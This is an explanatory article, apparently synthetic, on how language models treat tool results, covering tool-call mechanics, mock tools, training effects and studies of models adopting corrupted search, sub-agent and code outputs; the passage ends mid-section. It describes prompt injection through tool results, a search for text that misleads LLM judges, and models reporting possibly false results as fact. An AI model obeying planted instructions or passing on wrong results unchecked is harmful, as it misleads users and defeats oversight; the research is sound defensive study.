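# How language models treat tool results as facts, and whether fictional tools change their behaviour

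## What happens in a tool call, and what the model can see of it

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce answers, essays or code. The model cannot look up an exchange rate, send an email or read a customer's account on its own, so developers give it tools by describing functions to it in words. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, which is structured text that names a function and supplies its arguments. The software around the model, called the *harness*, detects the call and runs the function or imitates it. It then adds the answer, called the *tool result*, to the model's context, the text that the model works from.

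AI agents that search, program or handle payments are mostly language models in a loop of this kind, and they act on whatever text the tools return. This raises the questions of how far they rely on that text when it is wrong, and whether they behave differently when no working tool produced it, as in many safety tests. The answers to both depend on how much information reaches the model, which is rather little.

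### One call from start to finish

For example, the developer of a bank's customer assistant might give the model a function, `get_balance`, that takes an account number. A customer then asks whether she can afford a €900 rent payment.

Before it calls a tool, a model has only a description of it. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers who build on the company's GPT models, defines a tool as "a piece of functionality that we tell the model it has access to". OpenAI's servers insert the function definitions into the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation, where they take up room like any other text. In harmony, the conversation format of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, each definition is a short declaration with the function's name, its arguments and a comment on what it is for. OpenAI's guide to harmony tells developers to always declare the return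 type as "any", so the declaration doesn't specify what a genuine result looks like unless the developer describes it in the comment. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, the model never receives the code behind the function, only the schema (the formal description of name and arguments) and the result that the developer returns.

Next, the model writes the call. In harmony, it writes a header that names the function as recipient, then the arguments, say `{"account": "4471"}`, then a special marker at which the software stops generating. Nothing has happened at the bank yet. In *The Minutiae of Tool-calling*, Bölük (2026) objects to the phrase "the model decided to call a tool", because the model is only predicting the next token in text with delimiters in it. He illustrates this with a toy game in which a model has 24 turns to find a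 five-digit door code, played through five different interfaces. Four used declared tools of varying design. In the fifth, the model had no tools and typed an emoji and some digits into its reply, which outside code then extracted. The emoji version won ten games out of ten, and Claude Opus with declared tools used two to three times as many tokens to match it. The game supports his view that a tool call is only text that a harness is written to interpret in a certain way, but ten rounds can't settle which interface is best for real work, and Bölük himself uses ordinary tool calls.

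The harness then parses the call, may check it, and runs the function. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic puts it. According to Bölük, a limit in the schema, such as a description saying that an account number has four digits, is documentation until outside code enforces it. The harness also has to handle garbled calls. Usually all this happens in the developer's own application. For a few tools, including web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and returns the output to the model, normally before the developer sees anything. In both cases, the model produces text and receives text back.

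The harness then writes the result into the context. Harmony puts it in a new message, with the function's name in place of the speaker's role. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the result goes inside a message with the user's role and has an identifier that matches it to the call, an optional content field and an optional error flag. The application sets that flag, so if the bank's server crashes and the harness returns an old figure without the flag, the model receives no sign of the crash. If the content field is empty, the model receives only an acknowledgement that its call was answered.

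Finally, the harness runs the model again on everything so far: the tool's description, the customer's question, the call and the result. The model might then answer, "Yes, your balance of €1,240.50 covers the rent", or make another call. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, notes that developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never generated. The application, not the model, assigns the role labels. So when a model sees a call to `get_balance` labelled "assistant" in its context, the label doesn't guarantee that the model made that call.

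### Four sources for one balance

Suppose the result reads `{"balance": 1240.50, "currency": "EUR"}`. At least four different things may have happened outside the model.

| Source of the result | What happens outside the model | Text in the model's context | Is it the customer's real balance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | The harness queries the bank's records | `{"balance": 1240.50, "currency": "EUR"}` | Yes |
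| Fixed mock | A stand-in function returns a line that a developer typed in beforehand | The same | Only by coincidence |
| LLM-simulated tool | Another language model reads the call and writes a believable answer | The same | Only by coincidence |
| Corrupted return | The harness queries the bank's records, and a fault or an intruder changes the figure on the way back | The same | No, she has €124.05 |

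Fixed mocks are ordinary. The worked example in OpenAI's guide is a horoscope function that attaches the same sentence, about befriending a baby otter next Tuesday, to whichever star sign the model supplies. The sentence goes into the same field that would hold a real service's output.

Neither harmony nor Anthropic's format reserves a field for where the content came from. A developer could label a result as coming from the live database, but a mock could include the same label. A cryptographic signature would not help much either, because the model would normally need another tool to check it, and that tool's answer would also be a tool result.

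In practice the four sources often produce slightly different text, and a model may pick up on the differences. But when the text is the same, the model can judge a result only by how plausible it is, whether it agrees with other things in the context, and what the surroundings suggest.

A model can sometimes spot a wrong tool result by checking it against its own knowledge or arithmetic, as when a calculator returns 5 for 2 + 2. A wrong bank balance is harder to spot, because the training data don't contain the right answer and almost any ordinary figure is plausible. The model could notice that a balance of minus nine trillion euros is implausible, but not that €1,240.50 should have been €124.05.

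The model can check a tool's consistency only by comparing results from more than one call. Suppose the customer moves €200 to a savings account and the model looks up the balance again. The live system should now return €1,040.50, while the fixed mock still returns €1,240.50. The LLM-simulated tool returns the right balance if the simulating model can see the earlier calls and keeps track of them. Otherwise it may return any figure. An unchanged balance doesn't prove that the tool is a mock, since a real bank may take a day to book a transfer, and a simulator that tracks earlier calls correctly will always pass this check.

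Context is still weaker evidence of whether a tool is real, though sometimes the model has nothing else to go on. An account holder called Test User, a date in the wrong year, or a remark in the instructions about a demonstration would all make it more likely that the tool is a mock. But a careful test designer removes such clues. Real systems also contain many placeholder names and stale dates, so a model that treats every oddity as a sign of simulation will sometimes mistake a real bank's system for a mock.

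### Believing, acting and obeying

"Does the model trust its tools?" combines three questions that can have different answers in the same conversation. The first is whether the model believes the content of a result, for example whether it takes €1,240.50 to be the balance and answers accordingly. The second is whether it believes that its call had a real effect. The third is whether it obeys instructions that appear in a result. Here "believes" describes what the model writes and does in response to the text, and implies nothing about an inner life.

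Anthropic says it wants Claude to trust some tool results more than others. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's description of the character and conduct it wants from its models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and ask it to be sceptical of unreliable websites. This is sensible advice, but it assumes that the model knows which tool it is dealing with, and the model has only a name and a description that somebody else wrote to identify it by.

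The question about effects arises when a call is supposed to change something. Anthropic says that a model can describe sending an email or updating a record, but only a tool can do it. OpenAI asks its models to take extra care because some calls have side effects, such as deleting a file, that are hard or impossible to reverse. Suppose the bank assistant calls a function `transfer` and the result reads "completed". The model may believe that money is now in another account. Or it may suspect a rehearsal and still tell the customer that the transfer went through, because that is the result it received. The customer would get the same answer in both cases, so the answer alone doesn't show which the model believed. A model could also doubt a figure without doubting an effect, for example by thinking a balance is out of date while having no doubt that its transfer moved real money.

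The companies' firmest rules are about whether a model should obey instructions in a tool result. Suppose the balance comes back with an extra sentence telling the assistant to send the customer's details elsewhere. OpenAI gives tool messages "No Authority", which means a model should not follow instructions in them unless someone with authority, such as the developer or the user, has told it to. The harmony guide ranks the roles, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat such instructions as information, not as commands.

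The hierarchy ranks who may give the model orders, so a tool result can lack authority and still be credible. It may well be the most accurate text in the conversation, and the tool would be useless if the model disregarded it. A model can also follow the hierarchy by ignoring every planted instruction, and still tell the customer that she has €1,240.50 when she has a tenth of that.

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and an answer may contain text meant to sway the judge. If tool results rank lowest in authority, presenting the answer as a tool result should protect the judge. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026), by two researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested this idea. They wrote a tool description, a call the judge had supposedly made and a result containing the answer, but the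 tool did not exist. They compared this with ordinary layouts on seven models and three judging tasks. For each combination, they ran an automated search 18 times for misleading text that would work on many questions, then tried the best finds on questions the search had not used.

The mock tool mostly failed to protect the judge. In 60 comparisons between a layout with the mock tool and one without, the judge was easier to mislead with the tool in 29 and harder to mislead in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive. The clearest results came from a task where the judge marks school mathematics answers as correct or incorrect. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed worthless answers 43% of the time when everything was in a single user message, and 91% of the time when the answer came as a tool result. For GPT-5.4 the rates were 28% and 60%. An explicit warning not to trust the answer cut GPT-5.4's rate to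 2% when the answer was in the user's message, but the rate with the mock tool was 63% even with a warning.

Some of the misleading texts were written as orders. Others made false statements about the answer, which a judge could believe without obeying anyone. Gros and Gleave speculate that models learn to trust tool results in training, where tools are often a source of truth. Their results varied a good deal from one search to the next, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. When they replayed the mathematics texts on GPT-5.4-mini with a medium reasoning setting, the mock tool's disadvantage disappeared, although some of the texts still worked. The finding therefore applies to particular models in particular settings, but it is enough to refute the assumption that text with the lowest rank for giving orders also has the least influence on what a model concludes.

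### Kinds of fictional tool

A fictional tool interface is a tool that the context presents as working, although it does nothing, does not exist or only imitates a real tool. The harness handles a call differently in each case.

An inert tool accepts the call and has no effect. The bank's developer might describe `report_fraud` as a function that alerts a team of investigators, but write code that only returns "Report received". The result gives the model almost nothing to believe or doubt, so the main question is whether the model thinks the report reached anyone.

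An absent tool is described to the model but has no software behind it. For example, the instructions may say that the model can browse the web when no software is there to read its calls. The model can then say that it has no such tool, write a call that nothing receives, or carry on and write the result itself. A tool can also be partly absent, when the software includes a function that is missing from the model's official list. Czapla (2026), in *The unauthorized tool call problem*, found that models nearly always decline to call a function that is missing from their list but occasionally call one that the conversation merely mentions. The function then runs unless the provider or the harness checks the name.

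A mock tool imitates a real system and returns content that the model can use, either a fixed line of text or output from another language model. The imitation may be crude, like the horoscope function, or as detailed as a simulated bank with customers, transfers and error messages. A mock tool raises all three questions at once, because the model can treat the balance as accurate, treat the transfer as real and follow an instruction in a simulated email.

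The corrupted return in the bank example belongs to none of these kinds, because the tool is real and only the figure is wrong. A mock can also return a true figure, for instance by replaying a recorded answer from the live system. Whether the content is false is therefore separate from whether the tool is fictional, and experiments usually vary one at a time. Planting a wrong balance tests how readily a model believes a result. If an experiment uses a mock transfer function instead, it shows what the model does with other people's money only if the model believes the money is real.

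## Why training teaches models to rely on tool results

Gros and Gleave speculated that their judge models were easier to mislead through a tool result because tools are often a source of truth in training. Much of a model's training fits that explanation. Developers first train a model on a large body of text (pretraining), then on transcripts of the behaviour they want (supervised fine-tuning), and then usually by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding success (reinforcement learning). Training with tools usually happens in the last two stages, which both tend to reward a model for using a tool's result far more often than for questioning it.

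### Learning from transcripts

In supervised fine-tuning, the model works through a finished transcript. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and the training software adjusts the model to make the token that really comes next more likely. The quantity that the software tries to reduce is the loss:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to that token. A token with probability 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one with probability 0.05 adds about 3. The factor $m_t$ is the loss mask. When the developer sets it to 0, the token adds nothing to the loss, however badly the model predicted it.

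Developers normally set the mask to 0 on tool results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, assigns 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 to tool results and retrieved passages, because the model didn't choose those tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same rule to every token outside the assistant's turns, since training on the rest wastes effort and can lead a model to memorise its prompts. For the bank assistant of the previous section, the mask looks like this:

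| Segment | Text | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's question | Can I afford the €900 rent? | 0 |
| Tool call | `get_balance`, account 4471 | 1 |
| Tool result | 1240.50, EUR | 0 |
| Final answer | Yes, your balance of €1,240.50 covers the rent | 1 |

Although the result is masked, it is still in the context when the model predicts the answer, and the digits of "€1,240.50" in the answer do count towards the loss. They appear nowhere else in the transcript, so the model can predict them well only by copying them from the result. Training on many thousands of such transcripts should give the model a strong habit of using the content of results in its answers. The model gets no practice at predicting what the bank will return, which might have helped it notice a surprising figure.

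Whether a model learns to trust tool results depends on how the answers in its training transcripts treat those results, not on the mask alone. Usually, the answer simply uses a correct result. If the transcripts instead showed an assistant writing "the calculator returned 5, but 2 + 2 is 4", training with the same mask would teach the model to correct its calculator.

In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 transcripts of work in a computer terminal, where the terminal's output made up about 45% of the tokens. They trained one version of each model with the usual mask and another to predict the terminal's output as well. The masked versions became worse at predicting that output than the models had been before fine-tuning.

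The two versions performed about equally well on terminal tasks before reinforcement learning, but they diverged after identical reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 such tasks, the smaller model succeeded in 7.2% of single attempts if it had learned to predict output and in 5.6% if it had not. With the extra training, the larger model did slightly worse on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but better when it had 16 attempts at each task (27.0% against 23.6%). *ECHO* (2026) adds a similar prediction loss during reinforcement learning. Masking is therefore a convention that developers can drop. Zhang and colleagues measured success at tasks, not belief in wrong results, so their work doesn't show whether dropping it would make models more sceptical. It seems reasonable to guess that a model that predicts a tool's output poorly will also be poor at spotting the tool's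 errors.

### ReAct and Toolformer

Some early projects aimed to make models rely on tool results. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) wanted to replace invented facts with retrieved ones, so they had a model alternate between a thought, an action and an observation. The model might write that it needs to find out when a magazine was founded, search Wikipedia for the magazine, receive the first five sentences of the article, and then write its next thought. They examined 50 wrong answers from this method and 50 from a model that reasoned without tools. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. Searches that returned nothing useful caused 23% of the failures with tools, which shows that the model now depended on the quality of its search results.

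Most of this work used a fixed model with a few examples in its prompt, but Yao and colleagues also fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 transcripts. Those models learned to write the observations as well as the thoughts and actions, so masking was not yet standard practice. All 3,000 transcripts ended in correct answers. This is an obvious way to choose training data, but it removes the cases in which a misleading observation led the model to a wrong answer, so most of the remaining observations were worth following.

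Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, made the usefulness of a result the criterion for keeping it. They took ordinary web text and had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, propose places where a call to a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator or a question-answering system might help. Software ran the calls. For each one they then compared two losses on the words that followed in the original text:

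$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau$$

$L^+$ is the loss when the model is given both the call and its result. $L^-$ is the lower of the losses with no call and with the call but not its result. Toolformer kept a call only if its result reduced the loss by at least the threshold $\tau$, inserted it into the text, and fine-tuned the model on the combined text.

One sentence in the data gives the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. The question-answering tool returned the same figure, which reduced the loss by 2.08, enough for the call to pass a threshold of 2. In another text, about "85 patients (23%)", the model used the calculator to divide 85 by 23. The answer, 3.70, made the following words slightly harder to predict, so the filter would reject that call.

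The filter measures whether a result helps to predict the text, which can differ from whether it is true. If the web page had given a wrong length for the Nile and the tool the right one, the filter would probably have discarded the call, and if both had contained the same mistake, it would probably have kept it. Either way, the surviving examples are ones in which the text goes on to agree with the tool. A few useless calls also got through, including a search for "fast train success" that returned a passage about a hit single. Schick and colleagues thought that some of this noise could be useful because it forces the model not to "always blindly follow" its results. This was a remark, not a finding, but it is an early version of the idea that unreliable tools in training might teach caution.

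On ASDiv, a set of school mathematics problems, the finished model scored 40.4% with its tools and 14.8% when the researchers disabled them. A developer who wants a useful model therefore has good reason to encourage it to rely on tools.

### What the reward favours

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own transcripts. With GRPO, a widely used method, it makes several attempts at the same task and software scores each one. Training then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Tool results usually stay masked. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, keeps the returned rows in the context but leaves them out of the objective, so that the model learns when and how to inspect a database rather than to recite its contents.

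According to *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), supervised training limits a model to the patterns of tool use in its transcripts, and several research groups have turned to reinforcement learning to get more adaptive behaviour. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own policy for handling results, but that policy depends on how often the tools in training are right.

Suppose a tool is right 98% of the time in training, and the model's own answer is right 90% of the time. Assume their errors are independent and that they give different answers when both are wrong. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions with this tool and with one that is right only half the time.

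| Outcome in 1,000 questions | Tool right 98% of the time | Tool right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 882 | 450 |
| Tool right, model wrong | 98 | 50 |
| Tool wrong, model right | 18 | 450 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 2 | 50 |
| Chance that the tool is right when they disagree | 98/118, about 0.83 | 50/550, about 0.09 |

The last row is Bayes' rule applied to a disagreement. For the reliable tool:

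$$P(\text{tool right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{0.98 \times 0.10}{0.98 \times 0.10 + 0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.10} \approx 0.83$$

Under these assumptions, a model does better by adopting the tool's answer whenever the tool is more reliable than the model. It gets 980 questions right if it always adopts the tool's answer and 900 if it always keeps its own, so the reward pushes it towards adoption. If the same model later works with the worse tool and has no sign of the change, it would get 500 questions right by adopting the tool's answers, compared with 900 by keeping its own.

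The calculation treats all questions alike, but a good policy would trust the tool less on questions the model finds easy. If the model is right 99.99% of the time on sums like 2 + 2, a calculator that disagrees with it on such a sum has only about one chance in 200 of being right, even if the calculator is right 98% of the time overall. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to make this distinction. But training rewards the model for overruling the tool on only 18 of the 1,000 questions, and for accepting the tool's answer over its own on 98. GRPO also learns from a question only when some attempts score better than others, so if every attempt at one of those 18 questions adopts the wrong result, all of them score zero and the model learns nothing from it.

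It is also generous to assume that the model's errors and the tool's errors are independent. A search engine may return the same mistaken web page that the model learned from in pretraining. The model and the search engine would then agree on the wrong answer, with no disagreement to suggest a mistake.

A reward that depends only on a correct final answer is also unaffected by warnings. An assistant that reports a wrong balance scores zero whether or not it adds that the figure looks odd. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) discusses how rewarding correctness alone can also encourage guessing and make a model's stated confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. Tools make this harder to fix because they add noise that the model doesn't control. The paper proposes including confidence in the reward, while still scoring every correct attempt above every incorrect one.

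### Training on invented tools

Training on real tools can be slow and expensive, and real accounts contain private data, so developers also train models on simulated tools. Often, language models invent the tools and tasks, one model plays the user, another writes the tool results, and a judge model keeps only the runs that met the task's criteria. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes such data for the language model Solar Open. Its developers expanded existing tool specifications into a larger synthetic set and simulated tasks in which the agent must choose tools and pass earlier results into later calls. Before any dedicated reinforcement learning, training on the simulated data alone brought the model to 60 points on Tau²-Bench, which tests agents that use tools in conversation with a user. The skills taught with invented tools evidently carry over to a separate benchmark.

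*GTM* (2025) describes a small language model that simulates tools while another model trains. In the paper's search and retrieval experiments, the simulator received the correct answer to the training question and generated the tool's response from it. No real searches took place during training, but the simulated results were meant to contain the right answer. The trained models used actual tools only in the final test. This setup is close to the reliable tool in the table, with the developer setting the reliability.

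Other simulated tasks have no outside facts to check a result against. If a simulator writes that an invented passenger has a seat on an invented flight, that is true within the task, and a judge would mark the agent's answer on that basis. An agent that replied that the booking might not exist would probably fail. This kind of training therefore rewards a model for treating made-up results as true. It may also favour interpreting a situation in whatever way lets the model finish its task, a possibility that comes up again with the models that mistook real systems for simulated ones. Both points follow from how such tasks are scored, and neither shows how far the habit extends to tools outside training.

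Simulated training does include some failures. The Solar Open developers list error handling and checking results among the skills they want to train, and a simulator can return error messages or leave a task half done. Developers can also add environments that actually run code, where a broken program fails its tests. But practice with error messages probably helps little with silent errors. When the bank's tool returns €1,240.50 instead of €124.05, nothing in the result indicates that something went wrong, as an error message would.

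### Authority is a separate lesson

Developers also train models to rank roles by whose instructions take priority, an ordering called the *instruction hierarchy*. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces it to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues. The paper describes the tool label as marking outside content that the model should incorporate but never obey, which agrees with the OpenAI and Anthropic rules in the previous section.

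A training example for this lesson might give the bank assistant a tool result containing a correct balance and a planted instruction. The example rewards the model for refusing the instruction and relying on the balance in the same answer. Such training may therefore strengthen reliance on tool results, and it gives the model no practice with wrong figures, which contain no instruction to refuse.

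A result phrased as an order can also be worth acting on. If a transfer fails with the message "limit exceeded, try an amount below €500", a sensible assistant may offer the customer a smaller transfer. The assistant doesn't have to obey a tool result, but the message is probably true, and acting on it helps with what the customer asked for.

The hierarchy also depends on a model being able to tell which text came from a tool. Ye and colleagues tested this in four open-weight models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the labels for each role and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could distinguish the roles only by the labels' effects on those activations. They then applied the probe to 200 real conversations after moving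 the users' messages into tool results. The probe still gave the user role a probability of 76–88%, depending on the model, and the tool role no more than 20%.

In one conversation with gpt-oss-20b, text in the style of the model's reasoning registered as its own reasoning with a probability of 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the text was labelled as the user's. So these models seem to represent the source of a passage largely by its style.

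The probes measure where a model perceives text as coming from, not what it believes about facts, and larger models may differ. Still, the finding complicates the idea that training teaches models to trust the tool label. A model may instead learn to trust text that looks like a tool result, such as a terse line of structured data, wherever it appears. The label and its surroundings must matter somewhat, since Gros and Gleave misled their judges more often when they moved the same kind of text from a user's message into a mock tool result. But their layout also added a tool description and a call, so the label alone may not have caused the difference.

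### Changing how reliable the tools are

One could test the whole explanation directly by training copies of one model with tools that are right 98%, 80% and 50% of the time, then giving every copy the same wrong results. If reliability in training produces reliance, the copy trained with the 98% tools should adopt the wrong results most often.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, ran a less direct version. They took three open-weight models that already relied heavily on search results and trained them further on a mix of correct and corrupted results. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in both cases lowered adoption by a few points in one model and raised it slightly in the other two.

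This counts against the simplest form of the explanation, in which a model quickly adjusts its trust to the tools it trains with. It doesn't refute the explanation, because a little extra training may not undo a habit learned over a much longer period. GRPO also gets little training signal when most attempts adopt the wrong result. A model trained with unreliable tools from the start might behave quite differently.

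Yang and colleagues also tested whether the same three models' activations reflected the errors. The models did arithmetic with a code-running tool, and the researchers corrupted results by changing the size of the returned numbers and, in half the problems, their sign. Probes on the activations just after the first result separated correct from corrupted results almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the models contained information that something was wrong, at least for sums they could partly work out themselves. The probes may have detected only that a number had an unlikely sign or size, and a model doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can find in it. Still, the result makes it less likely that models accept wrong arithmetic results because they can't detect the error. They might have no way to detect a wrong bank balance, which they can't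 work out themselves.

Pretraining, rather than training with tools, could also explain why models rely on tool results. Ordinary documents are mostly self-consistent, so a model may learn in pretraining to stay consistent with whatever is in its context, whether or not it came from a tool. If this were the only cause, a wrong statement should be equally persuasive from any source. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, six models adopted wrong code output far more often from a tool than from a user, but for web search the source made little difference. The conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool to call, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The results suggest that a general tendency to use the context could account for much of the reliance on search results, but that reliance on code output needs some further explanation. The most obvious candidate is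 training with dependable code tools.

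## How often models adopt wrong tool results

Early tests used short prompts and simple tools or none. *Tools Fail* (2024) had models do sums with a broken calculator that gave wrong answers without any error message. ClashEval, from the same year, put a false passage straight into the prompt and measured how often a model gave up a correct answer for the wrong one in the passage. Today's agents choose their own queries, make several calls and combine the results, so researchers have had to design new tests for them.

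The most detailed measurements come from Yang and colleagues, who also tried to retrain models on unreliable tools (see the previous section). Their main experiment covered 14 models and three tools. The tools either ran or returned prepared text, and the researchers changed the content before it reached the model, much as in the bank example.

### How the researchers planted the errors

The first tool was web search. The models answered 418 factual questions and could search as often as they liked within ten turns. Another language model rewrote the search results to contain a wrong answer the researchers had chosen in advance. There were three types of wrong answer. For a question about the chancellor of Germany, the plausible one was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. An unrelated one was "11", the correct answer to a different question. The third type used invented names, such as Teslan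 Fengrave, or extreme numbers. The rewriting also removed every detectable mention of the right answer, so a model that searched again in different words found the same error.

The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model that the first one can delegate work to. The task was to summarise three named documents, and each call returned a five-sentence summary without the document itself. The researchers either replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim and left the rest unchanged. For example, the altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer design behind most language models, described the Transformer as using convolution instead of attention.

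The third tool ran Python code for 300 arithmetic problems. Software multiplied every number in the output by a factor that stayed the same throughout a problem. If $o$ is the true output, the model received

$$o' = s \cdot o \cdot r^{d}, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

where $d$ is +1 or −1 and decides whether the number grows or shrinks, and $s$ is +1 or −1 and decides whether it keeps its sign. For the plausible errors $p$ lay between 1 and 100, and for the large ones between 101 and 10,000.

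One problem asks for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. With $p = 10$, the model would receive 7.751, 6.406, or the negative of either. It could catch the error by working out that $2.5^7$ is about 610, so the answer must be slightly above 7. It could also test the tool on a sum it already knows, such as 2 + 2, which would come back as 4.4.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the model's final answer uses the wrong content. For search, it counts only runs in which that content reached the model. A high adoption rate may only mean that the model could not have known the content was wrong, so Yang and colleagues also calculated an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

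| Tool and type of error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search, plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search, invented name or extreme number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search, unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent, main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent, false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code, wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code, wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

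These averages cover 14 models whose rates varied widely. For plausible search errors, adoption ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 67.7% of the plausible search errors but only 4.9% of the plausible code errors, the lowest code rate of any model. A model's adoption rate for one tool is therefore a poor guide to its rate for another.

The researchers tested two sizes of Qwen3, and both adopted fewer plausible errors from each of the three tools when they reasoned before answering. For the larger model, the adoption rate for plausible search errors fell from 75.7% to 57.7%. Larger size helped less consistently, since gpt-oss-120b adopted slightly more wrong code output than the much smaller gpt-oss-20b.

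### When adopting a wrong result is reasonable

An override rate above 50% may be reasonable, because a model isn't told in advance which of its own answers are right. On average, the 14 models answered 54.7% of the search questions correctly without searching. If ordinary search results are right nine times out of ten, then under the assumptions of the previous section's table, search would be right in about 80% of disagreements, and a model that always adopted the search result would do well.

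Many of the questions also concern facts that change. A model's training data can show who was Germany's chancellor when training ended, but not whether the country has held an election since, so the model should usually accept a newer source. The models did adopt wrong answers more often for fast-changing facts (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%).

The possibility that their knowledge was out of date only partly excuses the models, because the override rate was nearly the same for fast-changing facts (56.1%) and permanent ones (53.9%). If the models had been allowing for this possibility, they should have kept their correct answers about permanent facts more often. All 14 knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer after they saw the altered search results. They chose Albert II, a monkey that had reached space earlier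 but not orbit.

The search test was also harsher than most real searches, because every search returned a wrong answer and none returned the right one. A person might well accept the wrong answer too under those conditions. The 68.0% applies to a source that is consistently wrong, and one bad page among several good ones would probably have less effect. The summarising task has a similar limitation, since the agent never saw the documents. Adoption was 55.4% for papers published after the models' training, where the agent had little to compare a summary with, and 24.0% for well-known older papers.

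Adoption of wrong code output is harder to excuse, because arithmetic doesn't go out of date and the models solved 85.3% of the problems without the tool. The four GPT models each solved about that share or more, yet they adopted the wrong output on 49–60% of the problems they could solve on their own. However, Python almost never miscalculates, so trusting it is normally sensible if its answer is possible.

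### Results that could not be right

Half of the code errors reversed the sign, and the models were much better at rejecting those. They adopted 14.7% of the plausible-sized errors when the sign was wrong and 56.3% when it was right. The pattern is clearest for powers of positive numbers, which can't be negative. Seven of the 14 models adopted between 48% and 50% of the wrong powers, about as many as if they had rejected every negative result and accepted every positive one.

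The models didn't always make this check. The logarithms in the set were all positive too, yet gpt-oss-120b adopted the wrong result in every logarithm run, including those where that result had a minus sign. The models also adopted wrong results more often for logarithms (57.1%) than for additions (13.0%), presumably because sums are easier to check without a tool.

Search results followed a similar pattern. Models usually rejected "11" as the name of a chancellor, but they still adopted unrelated answers of this sort in more than one run in ten. They were about three times as likely to adopt an invented name or an extreme number. An invented name has the right form, and a model can't easily distinguish a politician who doesn't exist from one who took office after its training. So the models check plausibility to some extent, but they mostly catch answers of the wrong type or sign and often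 miss errors of ordinary size, such as a wrong bank balance.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

Because most of the 14 models are small or medium-sized, Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the search questions. These models adopted 49–59% of the plausible wrong answers, and their override rates were 33–40%. Both results are better than the main group's average, but each model tried each question only once with the tool and once without. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 13.6% to 54.5%. The results are precise enough to show that the problem isn't confined to small models, but not to rank these four.

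Results varied on longer tasks. On mathematical word problems, models replaced 21.4% of their correct answers with wrong code output. Two Gemma models almost never did this, while the other five did so 18–36% of the time. On questions that require facts from several articles, models replaced 47.3% of their correct answers with wrong search results.

The highest figure, 91.9%, comes from multiple-choice questions about long stories that only the sub-agent had read. It is less alarming than it looks, because many of the correct answers that the models abandoned after seeing the report were probably lucky guesses. Without the report, the models got 40.3% of these questions right, and guessing among four options would give 25%. An agent that is only guessing should sensibly defer to a report from a sub-agent that has read the story.

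In the last of these tests, the agent had to find a literary fact with search or a sub-agent, look up a matching value in a table, and calculate a result with code. Six models solved over 98% of these tasks when both tools were right. When both were wrong, they solved 26.2% with a sub-agent and 19.8% with search. Two separate chances to fail would produce scores about this low. In the sub-agent version, models adopted 49.1% of the wrong facts and 55.0% of the wrong calculations. If those errors were independent, a model would avoid both in about 23% of tasks.

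*Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) gives a comparable estimate, a probability of about 0.62 that an error planted in a single parameter leads to a wrong final answer. That estimate depends on which answers are judged wrong, and the paper's panel of three judge models agreed only moderately with people, scoring 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The search judge that Yang and colleagues used scored 0.94 on the same kind of scale, so their adoption rates for search rest on more reliable judgments.

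### The same error from a tool and from a user

In the six-model comparison from the previous section, Yang and colleagues presented the plausible errors in three ways: as an ordinary tool result, as content supplied by the user with an introduction such as "Here's what I found online:", and as text in the prompt under the heading "Context".

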